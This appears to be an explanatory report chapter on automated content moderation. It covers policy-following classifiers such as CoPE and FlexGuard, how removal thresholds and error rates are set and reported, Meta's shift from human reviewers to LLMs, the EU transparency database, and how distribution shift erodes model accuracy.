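The two models tied on the Ethos posts, the only ones from an outside benchmark. Zentropi's own test sets probably favour CoPE, which was trained on data labelled in the same way. Even so, matching GPT-4o at a small fraction of its size is useful. CoPE was weakest on harassment, where its precision was 69%, so almost a third of the posts it flagged were not harassment. GPT-4o wrongly flagged no posts as harassment but missed 83% of the actual cases.

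CoPE runs on a single graphics card and answers in under 200 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. That may be too slow to check posts before they appear, since *CoPE* puts the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds. Changing a rule only requires editing it, provided the new rule is about as clear as those in training. The team tested the model only in English.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy as input and comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download and run. It generates a chain of reasoning before its verdict and can return the rule it applied with a short explanation. OpenAI recommends writing the policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the rule, and four to six short borderline examples.

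The guide gives no accuracy figures. It suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly 300 to 450 words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's policy would fill about 60 prompts of the suggested length, and putting several policies into one prompt reduces accuracy somewhat.

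Because the reasoning takes time and computing power, OpenAI first runs small classifiers over its own content and sends only the relevant part to its internal version of the model. These classifiers must catch nearly all relevant content, because the policy-following model never receives what they miss. Editing the policy therefore cannot help catch a post like C if the classifiers have already passed it as harmless.

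### Adjusting strictness with a score

A platform sometimes wants to enforce the same rule more strictly in some places than in others, for example in a section for children. Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard, a model with 8 billion parameters that gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator picks a threshold, with suggested values of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

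The training data came from public datasets in which people had labelled each item only as safe or unsafe. An LLM scored each item against a written severity scale, and the researchers adjusted the scores to fit the original labels. On a sample of 1,000 items, the adjusted scores agreed with human annotators on 72% of prompts to chatbots and 65% of chatbot replies, so the scores are somewhat noisy.

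To test FlexGuard, people sorted 4,000 prompts and replies into five levels of severity. Strict enforcement counted everything above the lowest level as a violation, and loose enforcement counted only the top two. On prompts, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a leading safety model, fell from 83.0 under strict enforcement to 67.1 under loose, even with a threshold chosen separately for each setting. FlexGuard's fell from 84.0 to 78.3. On public tests with a single fixed definition of harm, FlexGuard did about as well as the best existing models, so its advantage is in handling changes of strictness. The examples were all English chatbot conversations, and results may differ for social media posts.

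Moving a threshold takes almost no effort, but it can only make enforcement stricter or looser. Suppose a team wants to keep post A and remove posts B and C, and a model scores them 30, 55 and 15. A threshold of 40 removes only B, and a threshold of 10 removes all three. No threshold can remove C and keep A, because C scores lower. Changing that order requires a different rule, which for FlexGuard means new scores and more training.

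Some newer models combine an editable policy with an adjustable score. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, which take a written policy and return a choice or a probability without generating text. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several of the tests. Its confidence scores helped in deciding which posts to send to human reviewers, but they were not consistently calibrated, so verdicts given with 80% confidence were not reliably right 80% of the time. Laya did less well. Adding past decisions to its input often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from innocent posts.

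### Five problems with policy as instruction

Palla and colleagues at Spotify name five problems with using a policy as a prompt: converting the policy into a prompt, sensitivity to structure and format, the technology's influence on the policy itself, the changing roles of policy and engineering teams, and accountability.

Converting a policy into a prompt is difficult because the prompt states the rule only once, whereas a labelled dataset illustrates it thousands of times, so a few misunderstandings tend to average out. If an LLM interprets "joke" too broadly, it applies that interpretation to every post. Comparing its decisions with human labels is the only dependable way to detect such mistakes, so a team still has to label posts. If 2.7% of posts break the rules, as in the Bluesky sample, the team has to label about 3,700 random posts to find 100 violations, and must revisit those labels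 when the rule changes. This is less work than building a training set of 10,000, but the saving is smaller than it first appears.

To measure sensitivity to wording, Palla and colleagues used 2,115 playlist requests labelled by a music platform's moderators. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated LLM, the same policy in several wordings with nearly the same meaning, and ran each five times. The model did best with a version that used bullet points and sections, and worst with a wordy one. It was almost equally accurate with altered punctuation (78.90%) and with shorter phrasing (78.97%), but its accuracy within categories such as hate or self-harm differed between these two versions, so it was making different mistakes, much as with the two versions of the harassment rule above. Putting the policy in a file format such as JSON or XML also changed the results.

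Newer models may be steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same as the researchers added detail to the policy, which is a slightly different test from rewording it. Still, if 4% of verdicts change in a random sample of 1,000 posts, that is 40 posts, more than all the violations in the Bluesky sample. A team can catch these changes by running the old and new prompts on the same posts and reading the ones whose verdict changed. In the harassment example, this would have turned up post B.

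The technology may also influence what the policy says. Palla and colleagues call this technological determinism, and worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that LLMs handle well over rules that suit their users. The instructions for the newer models already lean this way. OpenAI tells policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually". CoPE's developers left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, because such rules would have made the training labels unreliable. That is sensible engineering, but the post by the woman recovering from anorexia could only be judged by her purpose. A platform that relied on CoPE would be tempted to ban posts that state very low weights instead.

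Problems of roles and accountability both arise because anyone who edits the prompt is changing the policy. An engineer who turns paragraphs into bullet points to raise accuracy may change which posts stay up without the policy team's agreement. A bad decision may come from the policy's wording, the LLM's handling of it or both, and the people responsible may work for different companies. Palla and colleagues suggest keeping a full history of every prompt with the reason for each change. Software teams already log every code change automatically, so recording trivial edits should add less overhead than they fear. Testing each edit takes more work, but no edit can be assumed harmless, since even a change in punctuation can alter the model's decisions.

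### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Two training runs with the same rule and the same labels can produce models that classify particular posts differently. Gomez and colleagues trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best public model and compared their classifications.

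On 34% of the test texts, at least one version disagreed with another. This figure grows with the number of versions compared. A more relevant figure for a company replacing one model with another is how often two randomly chosen versions disagree, which was 8.3% of the time. A second type of classifier gave similar results, with 24% and 6.9%. The researchers call this disagreement between versions predictive multiplicity.

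Suppose someone's post is among those 34%. She is told it broke the harassment rule, but an equally accurate version of the model trained with a different seed might have left it up. Posting it again would not help, because the same model would remove it again. She cannot tell her case from a clear violation, and neither can the company unless it has trained a second version to compare. An appeal can correct this only if a person or a different model decides it.

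Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure because limits on speech should follow from a rule. The comparison is somewhat too strong. On the contested texts, the versions split about 86 to 14 on average, far from the even split of a coin flip. The test texts were also unusually hard, whereas most posts on a real platform are plainly harmless. Human disagreement about hard cases cannot fully explain the arbitrariness, because the models also contradicted each other on some texts that human raters had judged unanimously. In the main experiment, the arbitrariness affected about 35% of texts about LGBTQ people and 30% of those about women or men as a group, so some groups get less consistent protection than others.

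A company could train two versions of the model and send the posts they disagree on to human reviewers. Reviewers would see 8.3% of posts if all were as hard as these texts, and probably a far smaller share of ordinary traffic.

Retraining a large LLM dozens of times to repeat this experiment would be very expensive. The nearest equivalent is to compare different LLMs that score equally well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, another freely available model, both had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. But their agreement on which label to apply, corrected for chance, was only 0.78. Some disagreements hardly mattered, such as "sexual" versus "porn", but others affected whether a post counted as a violation.

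The researchers also asked both models to name the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts. Where Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it "safe", Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A user whose post was removed would therefore get an explanation that quotes a real rule, without knowing that an equally accurate model would have quoted a different rule and left the post up.

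## Setting the removal threshold and counting the errors

A company's removal threshold determines how many posts it will remove that break no rules and how many violations it will miss. The company also decides how to count these errors, and the same errors can look common or very rare depending on which total it divides them by.

### One model and a million posts

Suppose users publish a million posts, and 0.5% of them break the harassment rule. That share is the prevalence. The model flags 80% of the violations, which is its recall, and 0.05% of the posts that follow the rule, which is its false positive rate. The platform removes everything the model flags.

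| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Innocent | 498 | 994,502 | 995,000 |
| Total | 4,498 | 995,502 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 4,000 / 4,498 = 89%. The model removes only one innocent post in 2,000, but one removal in nine is a mistake because innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1.

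Precision therefore depends on prevalence as well as on the model. If only 500 of the million posts broke the rule, the same model would remove 400 violating posts and about 500 acceptable ones, and its precision would be 44%. A team that moves a model from a forum full of abuse to one with little abuse can expect a similar drop in precision.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the model judges correctly, is 99.85% in the example, but a model that removed nothing would score 99.5%. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show with real data that a poor filter can score highly. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless, but its accuracy was nearly 95%.

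The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it defines neither. Wei and colleagues worry that each company will choose the measure that makes it look best. They argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, reported separately. A single combined score would not show whether a platform errs by interfering with lawful speech (low precision) or by leaving people exposed to illegal content such as hate speech (low recall).

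Prevalence can also mean either a share of posts or a share of views. The example counts posts, but Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of views that go to violating content, on the grounds that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes does far more harm than one seen ten times in half an hour. The 1,000 missed posts are 0.1% of the posts that stay up. If every post gets 100 views, they also get 0.1% of views, but if one of them gets a million views instead, their share rises to about 1.1%.

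### Moving the threshold

The table below shows possible results for the same model at three thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the other two are invented to be consistent with it.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 498 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 2,985 | 60% |

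Most posts above a 50% threshold score much higher than 50%, so fewer than half of the removals are wrong. The doubtful removals are those near the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% catches 500 more violations and removes 2,487 more innocent posts, about five for each violation. Only 17% of these extra removals are correct, but overall precision is still 60% because it also counts the easy cases with high scores. A team considering a new threshold should look at the posts between the old threshold and the new one, since only their treatment will change.

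The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *M* the cost of leaving a violation up and *W* the cost of removing an innocent post. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Removal is the better choice when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. A company that uses 90% is acting as if one wrongful removal were as bad as nine missed violations, which might suit a rule against rudeness. Using 5% implies that one missed violation is as bad as 19 wrongful removals, which might suit a rule against death threats. This reasoning works only if the model's scores are calibrated, which a team has to check against human labels.

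### Removing, demoting or asking a person

Besides leaving a post up or removing it, a platform can demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Suppose that leaving up a violation does 10 units of harm and removing an innocent post does 20. Demotion halves a post's audience, so a demoted violation does 5 units of harm. Demoting an innocent post does 4, which is less than half of 20 because the post stays up and its author receives no penalty. Human review counts as 2 units, for pay and delay, and for simplicity we assume the reviewer is always right.

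| Action | Expected cost | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 10*p* | **1.0** | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Demote | 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.95 |
| Remove | 20(1 − *p*) | 18.0 | 8.0 | **1.0** |
| Send to a reviewer | 2 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.0 |

With these costs, the platform should leave up posts below 20%, remove those above 90% and send the rest to reviewers. If it has no reviewers to spare, it should demote posts between 44% and 76%, so demotion is mainly a substitute for human judgement.

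The case for demotion also depends on demotion being mild. If demoting an innocent post did 10 units of harm, exactly half as much as removing it, the expected harm from demotion would always be the average of the expected harms from leaving the post up and removing it, so demotion could never do better than the better of those two options. Demotion may also be less mild than it looks, since users who don't know about it can't appeal.

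Reviewers make mistakes, and a post may spread widely while it waits for review. Facebook compared its removal queue to triage in an emergency room, with the most damaging cases going first. By the same reasoning, when two posts are equally doubtful, reviewers should first check the one likely to reach more people.

### What deletion does to later behaviour

The harms counted above are only those done by the post itself, but removing a post may also change what people write next. A company can't easily test this with a randomized experiment, because it would have to knowingly leave threats up. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, avoided this problem by using the threshold itself. Cheng worked at Meta, and the team had data on 412 million public Facebook comments that American adults wrote in English in the summer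 of 2022.

A model scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, so that readers saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned their authors. Comments just above a threshold are much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in what happens afterwards is probably due to Facebook's action.

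Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold because users reported them, and other systems prevented the deletion of some above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 40 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.04 per user, each deletion prevents 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 violations on average.

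In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion led to 0.95 fewer later comments that Facebook hid or deleted (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.59). This is a large effect, since threads just below the threshold had about 1.5 such comments. The reduction was still 0.88 without the original author's comments, which suggests that the deletion stopped other people from joining in. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

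In the week after a first-time offender's comment was deleted, the offender posted an average of 4.6 fewer comments than similar users just below the threshold, who averaged 13, so commenting fell by about a third. Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer comments per offender, against an average of 0.23 for the comparison users, so rule-breaking fell by about half. After four weeks the difference in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the drop in rule-breaking had lasted. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later behaviour, either within threads or by users.

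This is good evidence that deletion deters some rule-breaking, and it supports a somewhat lower deletion threshold than the harm of a single comment would justify. The evidence applies only to comments near the thresholds Facebook used in 2022. Hiding might have deterred rule-breaking at a higher threshold, and it reduces the number of people who see a threat even if the author's behavior doesn't change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured rule-breaking by counting Facebook's own interventions, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the model missed would appear to have reformed. The study also doesn't show how many of the deleted comments deserved deletion, although mistakes are most likely among comments nearest the threshold.

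### Counting what the model missed

The team can measure precision with relatively few labels by having people check a random sample of removed posts. In the million-post example, 400 labels would give the precision to within about three percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision because people have to find the violations the model missed among nearly a million posts that break no rules. To estimate the share of missed violations to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence, they would have to label about 95,500 randomly chosen posts. The FlexGuard annotators labeled 25 posts an hour when they worked from scratch. At that pace, the labeling would take over 3,800 hours, compared with 16 hours for precision.

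Wei and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which needs fewer labels. A second model sorts the posts left up into groups by how likely they are to break the rule. People label a small sample from each group to see how mixed it is, then do most of their labelling in the most mixed groups, where extra labels improve the estimate most. The team then combines the results, weighting each group by its size. On the news comments, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor sorting model wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still make every final judgement.

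### How one in eleven and one in a thousand can both be true

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. This means about one in eleven removals on Facebook and one in twelve on Instagram was wrong.

This figure divides the mistakes by the number of removals. A few months earlier, Meta had published a much smaller figure that divides them by everything people posted. According to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content that people produced on the two platforms in that quarter. In the million-post example, the same 498 mistakes are 11% of removals and 0.05% of posts. Meta gave both kinds of figure in the 2025 report, and they are consistent with each other.

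The 0.1% can reassure someone about to post a holiday photo, but one in eleven is the relevant figure for someone whose photo has just been removed. The 0.1% is also a less useful measure of how careful a company is, because it falls whenever people post more harmless material. It still amounts to 100 million of every 100 billion items.

Meta's page on *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label samples of the content the company acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. A removal therefore counts as correct if Meta's own labellers agree with it. Since people often disagree about what breaks a rule, some of the remaining 9% may be disputed cases rather than clear mistakes, and some of the 91% would look wrong to other people. The measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions. It may also count actions other than removals, since Meta sometimes describes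 it as a share of "actioned" content, a term that *Content actioned* (2024) extends to warning screens and disabled accounts.

A more serious problem is that the overall figure mostly reflects spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam per quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million for spam with 93% precision and 8 million for violence with 50% precision. Overall precision is then 92%, even though half of the removals for violence are wrong. Meta avoids this error in its own counts by measuring precision separately for each type of harm. If it published those figures, outsiders would learn much more than they do from the average.

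A company can also raise its precision by removing less. In the earlier table, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cuts wrongful removals from 498 to 100 but doubles the missed violations. Meta said in 2025 that it was allowing more speech and using automated removal more selectively, so judging its precision also requires a measure of what it misses. The closest measure it publishes is prevalence, which stayed level for most kinds of content in the first half of 2026. That is mildly reassuring, though prevalence also changes with world events and with changes in how staff label the samples. It can't be converted into recall, because it is based on views while removals are counted in posts.

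### From human reviewers to LLMs

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems "over the next few years". It planned to rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reported that in early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. These results suggest that the systems find more violations, but they don't show how many innocent posts or accounts the systems also caught.

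The change went faster than the announcement implied. In June the *Financial Times* reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta wanted the share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise the report. Employees told the newspaper that the models were removing or hiding harmless content and that Meta could not measure their performance well enough. Meta denied this, and also denied that it was making the change to save money. It said that in its tests LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

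On 25 November, the *Guardian* published further accounts from anonymous Meta staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and AI systems that misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a bad decision. Meta repeated the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

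Meta hasn't said what it counted as a mistake, so its claim could be true whether wrongful removals fell or rose. Suppose human reviewers produce the results in the million-post example and LLMs find 4,400 violations, 10% more. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, these fall from 498 to 433, and precision rises from 89% to 91%. If it also includes missed violations, total mistakes fall from 1,498 to 1,303. Of these, 600 are missed violations and 703 are wrongful removals, 41% more than with human reviewers. Meta's employees would then be right that more harmless posts were being removed.

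The average could also hide differences between languages. Suppose human reviewers are equally good in every language, and LLMs make 20% fewer mistakes than they do in the languages that account for 90% of decisions, but 50% more in the rest. Overall, LLMs would make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes, or 13% fewer, but speakers of the smaller languages would be considerably worse off.

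The staff accounts are weaker evidence about how common the errors are. People who work on difficult cases see many mistakes and few of the routine decisions that went well, and some of them have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Their accounts are more persuasive about appeals, because staff know from experience whether anyone is left to answer them. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Across all platforms, it found a documented reply in only 98 of the 296 cases where the user was known to have appealed. Infobae notes that the figures cover only cases that one organisation could document, and that they don't establish that each decision was wrong or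 that AI made it.

Prevalence estimates may soon become harder to check too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make much larger samples practical. But if similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, both may miss the same kinds of insult, and measured prevalence would be lower than true prevalence. People would still have to label part of each sample independently to catch this.

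### What the EU database can show

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders one source of data that doesn't depend on which statistics a company chooses to publish. When a large platform removes a post, restricts its reach or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons and submit the statement to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical analysis of the database, calls it revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports, which gave only totals for periods of six months or more. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of eight social media platforms, covered 353 million statements, less than a quarter of the records.

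Researchers can use the database to compare how often platforms act and what reasons they give, but it is much less useful for counting errors. The platforms write the entries themselves and don't include the post, so researchers can't judge whether a removal was right or calculate precision from the database. They can't calculate recall either, because violations that a platform missed have no entries. Even the reasons can be too general to show which rule a platform applied. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses LLMs to match the database's categories to the platforms' own terms.

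Platforms must also publish regular reports. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), these include the error rate of their automated systems and the language skills of their moderators. An outsider could compare the reports over time to see whether Meta is losing reviewers in the languages its employees worry about. But outsiders would need a random sample of the posts Meta removed, including the text or images, to check its precision, and a sample of the posts it left up to check its recall.

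## Keeping a moderation model accurate as content changes

A model's recall and false positive rate measure its performance on one set of posts at one time. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a team used to build the model and the data the model now processes. A team that doesn't check for it may keep relying on figures that have been wrong for months.

### What changes after launch

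A war or an epidemic can fill a platform with topics that were missing from the training data. A model built in 2019 had no training examples of people arguing about pandemic lockdowns, so it had little basis for telling an angry post about lockdowns from an abusive one.

The share of posts that break the rules can also change even when the posts look much the same. For example, abuse of players may surge during a football tournament and fall afterwards. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) reports different shares of hateful tweets in its earlier and later data.

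Words change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A model that learned the word from recipes will probably miss the insult.

A moderation model can also become inaccurate when the policy changes. Early in 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports. A classifier trained on the old labels would have kept flagging posts that Meta now permitted.

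Users also adapt to enforcement. People who lose posts to a filter learn roughly what it catches and reword their next posts. Retraining helps for a while, but users can then learn the new filter. The recommender can also cause distribution shift by changing what people post.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard technical names for three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the posts, label shift is a change in the share of violations, and concept drift is a change in which posts count as violations. The names are useful because each kind of change shows up in different data. A program that compares this month's vocabulary with last year's may detect a new topic but can't detect a new rule, because changing the rule doesn't change the posts.

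### When violations become rarer

In the earlier example, 0.5% of a million posts broke the harassment rule, and the model had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose violations fall to 0.1% of posts and the model stays the same.

| | 0.5% of posts break the rule | 0.1% of posts break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations removed | 4,000 | 800 |
| Innocent posts removed | 498 | about 500 |
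| Precision | 89% | 62% |

The model removes about as many innocent posts as before, so the people who posted them are no worse off. But 38% of removals are now mistakes, and the threshold is out of date. Relative to innocent posts, violations are about a fifth as common as they were. A post that scores 50% used to have even odds of breaking the rule, and now the odds are about one to five, a 17% chance. To keep removing only posts that are more likely than not to be violations, the team has to raise the threshold to about 83%. It doesn't have to retrain the model, provided violations and innocent posts each look the same as before.

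### When the model also measures prevalence

A company can estimate prevalence cheaply from the share of posts its model flags. The flags include some innocent posts and leave out some violations, so

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the correction

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

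Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In the original example, the model flags 0.45% of posts, and (0.45% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%) gives the true prevalence of 0.5%.

The formula works only if the two error rates are current. Suppose users find new ways to insult each other, and recall falls from 80% to 60% without anyone noticing. The model now flags 0.35% of posts. The team still uses 80% in the formula and estimates prevalence at about 0.37%. Its chart shows harassment down by a quarter, although users are posting as much as before and the platform is leaving up twice as much of it.

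Checking the removed posts would not expose the mistake.

| | Recall has slipped | Violations really have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Violations removed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Innocent posts removed | 498 | 498 |
| Precision | 86% | 86% |
| Violations left up | 2,000 | 750 |

The two cases differ only in what the model left up. To tell them apart, people, or a system that plays no part in enforcement, can label a random sample of all posts without seeing the model's decisions. In a sample of 20,000 posts, they would find about 100 violations in the first case and about 75 in the second, and the model would have flagged 60 of them in either case. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish 60% recall from 80%, but labelling it takes 800 hours at 25 posts an hour.

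Pinterest's experiments may contain a mild version of the same problem. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the prevalence of various kinds of content from model scores. It sorts items into buckets by score and keeps updating its estimate of the true share in each bucket, using fresh LLM-labelled samples. The method generally works well. In about 300 audits, the 95% interval contained the estimate from direct LLM labelling 92% of the time.

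In one experiment, though, Pinterest filtered out items that scored above a cut-off. The score-based estimate showed a 27% fall in one kind of content, while direct labelling showed 19%. For a second kind, the figures were 36% and 23.5%. Chance could account for gaps of this size, and Xu and colleagues count the results as agreement. But the score-based estimate showed the larger fall both times, as one would expect, because removing high-scoring items tends to lower an estimate built from the same scores by more than it lowers the actual amount of that content.

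### Tests on later posts

Researchers often test a model on a random sample held out from its dataset, so the training and test posts come from the same weeks. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compares this with training on older posts and testing on newer ones. On tweets spanning three years, the F1 score of RoBERTa, a language model that predates current LLMs, was 16.9 points lower when the test posts were newer than the training posts. A similar model lost 9.7 points on another long-running dataset. The loss was under one point on two datasets covering short periods, but also on one covering eight years, so elapsed time is a poor guide to how much a model's performance has dropped.

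LLMs also seem to lose accuracy as content changes, even though they have been trained on far more text. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training data ran to October 2023. The researchers conclude that the models fail to keep up with changes in how people express hate.

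Their results suggest that most of this fall came from a drop in the share of posts that were hateful. One weak model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently called every post harmless, so its score shows what share really were harmless, which was about half in 2017 and about 70% in 2022. Combining those shares with GPT-4o's scores gives a recall of about 80% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from about 30% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, F1 would still have dropped to about 0.64, because precision falls when there are fewer hateful posts to find. The change in the share of hateful posts explains roughly three quarters of the decline. A team that tracks only F1 could easily retrain a model that needed a new threshold instead.

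Their second experiment avoids this problem. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning. The verdict should stay the same, but six of the 20 models changed it more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time. Rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks did not predict which models would do well on either experiment. The correlations were mostly negative, but with only 20 models none was clearly different from zero.

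Newer models recognise new insults much better than older ones do. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 innocent-looking Chinese expressions that have acquired a harmful sense, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They tested models on 490 sentences that used such terms in the harmful sense.

| System | Share of harmful sentences detected |
|---|---|
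| Five commercial moderation services | 0–26% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 92% |
| Small model trained to search the web | 93% |

GPT-4o judged 93% of sentences correctly in a separate test of ordinary hate speech, so the new terms caused its difficulty. The small model has 7 billion parameters and looks up words it doesn't recognize. Training and searches raised its detection rate from 52% to 94% on terms its base version didn't recognize.

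Search probably helps less in the first days after a new insult appears. Cui and colleagues included a term only if its harmful sense appeared on the first page of search results, so someone had already explained it online. Many insults appear on a platform before anyone explains them online.

*HALTT* (2026), a project to build a lexicon of hateful words covering more than a century, still reports that hate speech classifiers consistently perform much worse on data from after their training period. There is less evidence for current LLMs, but it is more encouraging. A platform that rents its model also faces the risk that the supplier may change it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of other models.

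### YouTube without its reviewers

A model's results can also change when human reviewers are unavailable. YouTube's software normally sends possible violations to human reviewers, who clear millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter. When the pandemic kept most reviewers at home in 2020, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove videos without review. It chose to remove more videos and accept lower accuracy, particularly for violent extremism and child safety (YouTube, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, 2020).

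YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, and its software found 95% of them first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The news site MyJoyOnline puts the first-quarter figure at six million. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 and appeals from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reports that reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000.

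People appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled from 25% to 50%. This suggests that a larger share of removals was wrong. In the later quarter, only 1.4% of removed videos were reinstated. If the appealed removals were typical, about half of all removals were mistakes, but users who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, so the true share is probably between 1.4% and 50%. Reviewing a random sample of removed videos would have given a direct estimate.

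YouTube limited the damage by putting extra staff on appeals and generally not issuing strikes against a channel for a video that no person had reviewed. Other companies could do the same. YouTube also pointed out that its reviewers' decisions train its models, so a company that goes without reviewers for long loses the labels it needs to keep its models current.

### Why Meta's prevalence figures moved

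Meta estimates prevalence from samples of views, which people have traditionally labelled by hand. It samples more heavily where violations are more common. Human labels avoid the circular measurement described above, but the figures still change for reasons unrelated to what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a reported rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of the people who label the samples.

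Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and the reports that followed give these explanations for later changes.

| Period | Change in measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Violent content on Facebook up from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce wrongful removals |
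| Q2 2025 | Nudity on Instagram up | Better measurement, with no real increase in views |
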